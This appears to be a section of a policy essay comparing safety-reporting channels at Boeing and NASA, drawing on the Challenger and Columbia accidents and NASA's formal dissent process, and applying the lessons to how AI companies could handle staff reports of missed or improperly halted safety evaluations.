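On January 5, 2024, a panel blew out of the side of a 737 MAX during an Alaska Airlines flight. After Boeing promoted its Speak Up reporting channel, submissions rose by more than 500% in the first two months of the year, according to Boeing's *2024 Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report* (2024). The increase for the whole year was 220%, according to the *2025 Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report* (2025). Submissions nearly quadrupled between 2023 and 2025, so they grew by less than 25% in 2025.

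Boeing interprets the increase as a sign of growing trust. The accident and the promotion could also explain much of it, and reports to the regulator rose even faster. The FAA received 126 whistleblower reports about Boeing from January 5 through May, compared with 11 in all of 2023, according to Bloomberg's *Boeing Whistleblower Tips to FAA Soar Since Door Panel Blowout* (2024). That is about 28 times the previous year's daily rate. At the Millstone nuclear plant, the best sign of recovery was that employees took a growing share of their concerns to the company instead of the regulator. Boeing's figures for early 2024 show the opposite trend, although the FAA's total started from a very low base.

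Boeing has since added a private dashboard to Speak Up where reporters can follow their case, and it no longer assigns a report to the reporter's direct manager. Boeing says this ensures that a third party handles each report. But the panel was concerned about managers investigating anyone in their own reporting chain, and the rule as Boeing describes it would still allow the direct manager's boss to investigate.

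Boeing employees who check the company's work for the FAA have reported less interference. In a survey by an outside company, 8.9% said in 2024 that they had experienced interference in the past year, down from 13.9% in 2022. About two-thirds of the more than 900 people invited responded, so 8.9% is roughly 54 people. Boeing reports that perceptions of interference in 2025 were still significantly better than in 2022. These employees have their own ombudsperson, who reports to a board committee twice a year, so their answers may not reflect the experience of ordinary mechanics.

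Less is known about the rest of the workforce. Boeing's *Employee pride rebounds with more work to do* (2026) summarizes a November 2025 survey in which 79% of staff said they were proud to work there and employees said they wanted leaders to listen and act. The summary doesn't give a figure for how many felt safe raising a concern.

Boeing also runs a separate ethics line that accepts safety concerns, so staff still have to choose between overlapping channels. According to Boeing (2026), the line received 4,624 requests for an investigation in the year to October 2025, and 72% of them contained enough information to investigate. The company substantiated 42%, close to the median for NAVEX's customers. This suggests the ethics line is fairly typical of those at large companies, but the figures show little about how Boeing treats an engineer who wants to stop a delivery.

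### Challenger

Engineers had told their managers about the fault that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger before it broke apart on January 28, 1986, killing its seven crew members. Morton Thiokol, which built the shuttle's booster rockets, sealed the joints between the rockets' segments with rubber O-rings. A year before the accident, engineers had found that hot gas had leaked past a seal during a launch at about 53°F. Rubber is stiffer and slower to close a gap when it is cold.

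In July 1985 the engineer Roger Boisjoly warned a Thiokol vice president in a memo that a failed joint could cause "a catastrophe of the highest order". The company set up a team to work on the seals, but its members soon complained that they couldn't get the support they needed.

On the evening before the launch, with below-freezing temperatures forecast, Thiokol's engineers held a conference call with NASA managers and recommended against launching below 53°F. The NASA managers objected strongly. Thiokol asked for a few minutes to confer privately, and Boisjoly and a colleague argued their case again. A senior executive then told the vice president of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers voted to approve the launch without asking the engineers to vote.

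Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the approval, so an executive in Utah signed it. The presidential commission on the accident found that the NASA officials who made the final decision never learned of the engineers' objections. After McDonald and Boisjoly testified, Thiokol took away much of McDonald's responsibility and restored it only when members of Congress protested.

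By then, NASA had been collecting safety reports from people outside the agency for almost ten years. But a system like ASRS would have done little for Boisjoly, because he had made no mistake that needed forgiving and everyone on the call knew his name. He needed a way to reach, that same night, the officials who could stop the launch. The managers had also reversed the burden of proof by asking whether the engineers could prove the launch was unsafe, rather than whether they could show it was safe.

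### Columbia

Seventeen years later, NASA lost the shuttle Columbia after engineers' concerns again failed to reach the right people. About 82 seconds after its launch on January 16, 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers who saw the impact on film made three requests, through different routes, for the Defense Department to photograph the wing in orbit. The chair of the mission's management team asked who had a formal requirement for the pictures, found no one who said they did, and ended the effort.

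Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer who helped lead the damage assessment, drafted an email calling the refusal wrong and "bordering on irresponsible". He showed it to a colleague but didn't send it to the mission's managers. He later explained that he hadn't wanted to jump the chain of command. Columbia broke apart on its return on February 1, killing its seven crew members. Photographs might not have saved them, because any repair or rescue would have been difficult and dangerous, but nobody could seriously consider one without photographs.

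The accident investigators criticized NASA for making engineers prove that they needed the pictures. An AI evaluator could face the same problem. If a manager won't approve another test unless the evaluator can show that the model is dangerous, the evaluator may need the results of that test to get it approved.

### NASA's reporting system and formal dissent

In 1987, between the Challenger and Columbia accidents, NASA set up the NASA Safety Reporting System, which lets employees and contractors report hazards to an outside contractor. The contractor removes the reporters' names and passes the reports to NASA's safety office. NASA intends the system for people who have had no satisfactory response from local managers or who fear reprisal.

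This system could help a technician who notices a hazard months before a launch. It was a poor fit for Rocha because he had only days, and his managers already knew what he wanted, so hiding his name would have gained him little.

After the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, NASA strengthened the independence of its technical experts and developed a formal dissent process. Someone who disagrees with a decision can accept it, support it while still disagreeing, or dissent formally. In a formal dissent, the two sides write down the facts they agree on, their positions and their reasons, and take the dispute to the next level of management. The dissenter receives a documented decision and can appeal as far as NASA's administrator.

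The process doesn't give the dissenter a veto. In 2006 NASA's chief engineer and its chief safety officer both opposed launching the shuttle Discovery because they worried that more foam could break off. The administrator, Michael Griffin, decided to launch anyway, but unlike the person who made the decision to launch Challenger in 1986, he knew who disagreed and why. The two officials didn't appeal, partly because the crew could have waited aboard the International Space Station for a rescue. Discovery returned safely, but that doesn't prove Griffin was right, since a risky launch usually succeeds.

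These dissenters were two of NASA's most senior officials. A junior engineer has to dissent under their own name and oppose people who may influence their next assignment, so the process works only if the agency also protects them from retaliation. The most useful feature of the process for an AI company is that both sides write down the facts they agree on. If an evaluator and a manager agreed in writing that nobody had run a required biological-weapons test, a director could decide within hours whether to hold the release.

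### Admitting an error and accusing a superior

Immunity helps people who could otherwise be punished for what they report. An evaluator who forgets to run a required test and realizes it after the release may be tempted to say nothing. If the company promised not to use the evaluator's own report against them, it would be more likely to learn about the missed test in time to limit the damage. Jasmine Wang, whom OpenAI dismissed, says she promptly reported opening an executive's message by accident. Under a program like ASAP, OpenAI could not have used such a report to discipline her, but it could still have used evidence it found independently.

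In AI, this promise would have to come mainly from the employer. The FAA's promise is valuable to pilots because the agency can suspend their certificates, but AI engineers need no license, and SB 53's penalties for breaching a framework fall on the company.

Boisjoly, Barnett and Salehpour reported what other people had done, so immunity is no help to someone in their position. They needed job protection and a recipient senior enough to overrule their managers. An ASAP committee isn't designed for this, because its usual remedies, such as retraining, are for the person who made the mistake, and the company can decline its wider recommendations.

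Some reports disclose both the reporter's own violation and someone else's. Suppose a manager tells a tester to stop a biological-weapons evaluation early, and the tester obeys, knowing that the framework requires the full run. The tester is probably the best witness, but also took part in the breach. The Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) excludes intentional violations, so an AI company that copied its rules would deny the tester protection in one of the cases where the company most needs the report. The company could instead protect anyone who promptly reports an improper instruction that they followed, while excluding the person who gave it.

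Some breaches of AI safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's evaluations that finished three days late or a run with the wrong settings, resemble a pilot's slip, and immunity would encourage staff to admit them. The most serious breaches are more likely to resemble Challenger, because a company can't release a major model without the approval of senior people. An engineer who reports a missing test often can't tell which kind of breach it is, so the channel has to both offer immunity to whoever should have run the test and send the report to someone who had no part in approving the release.
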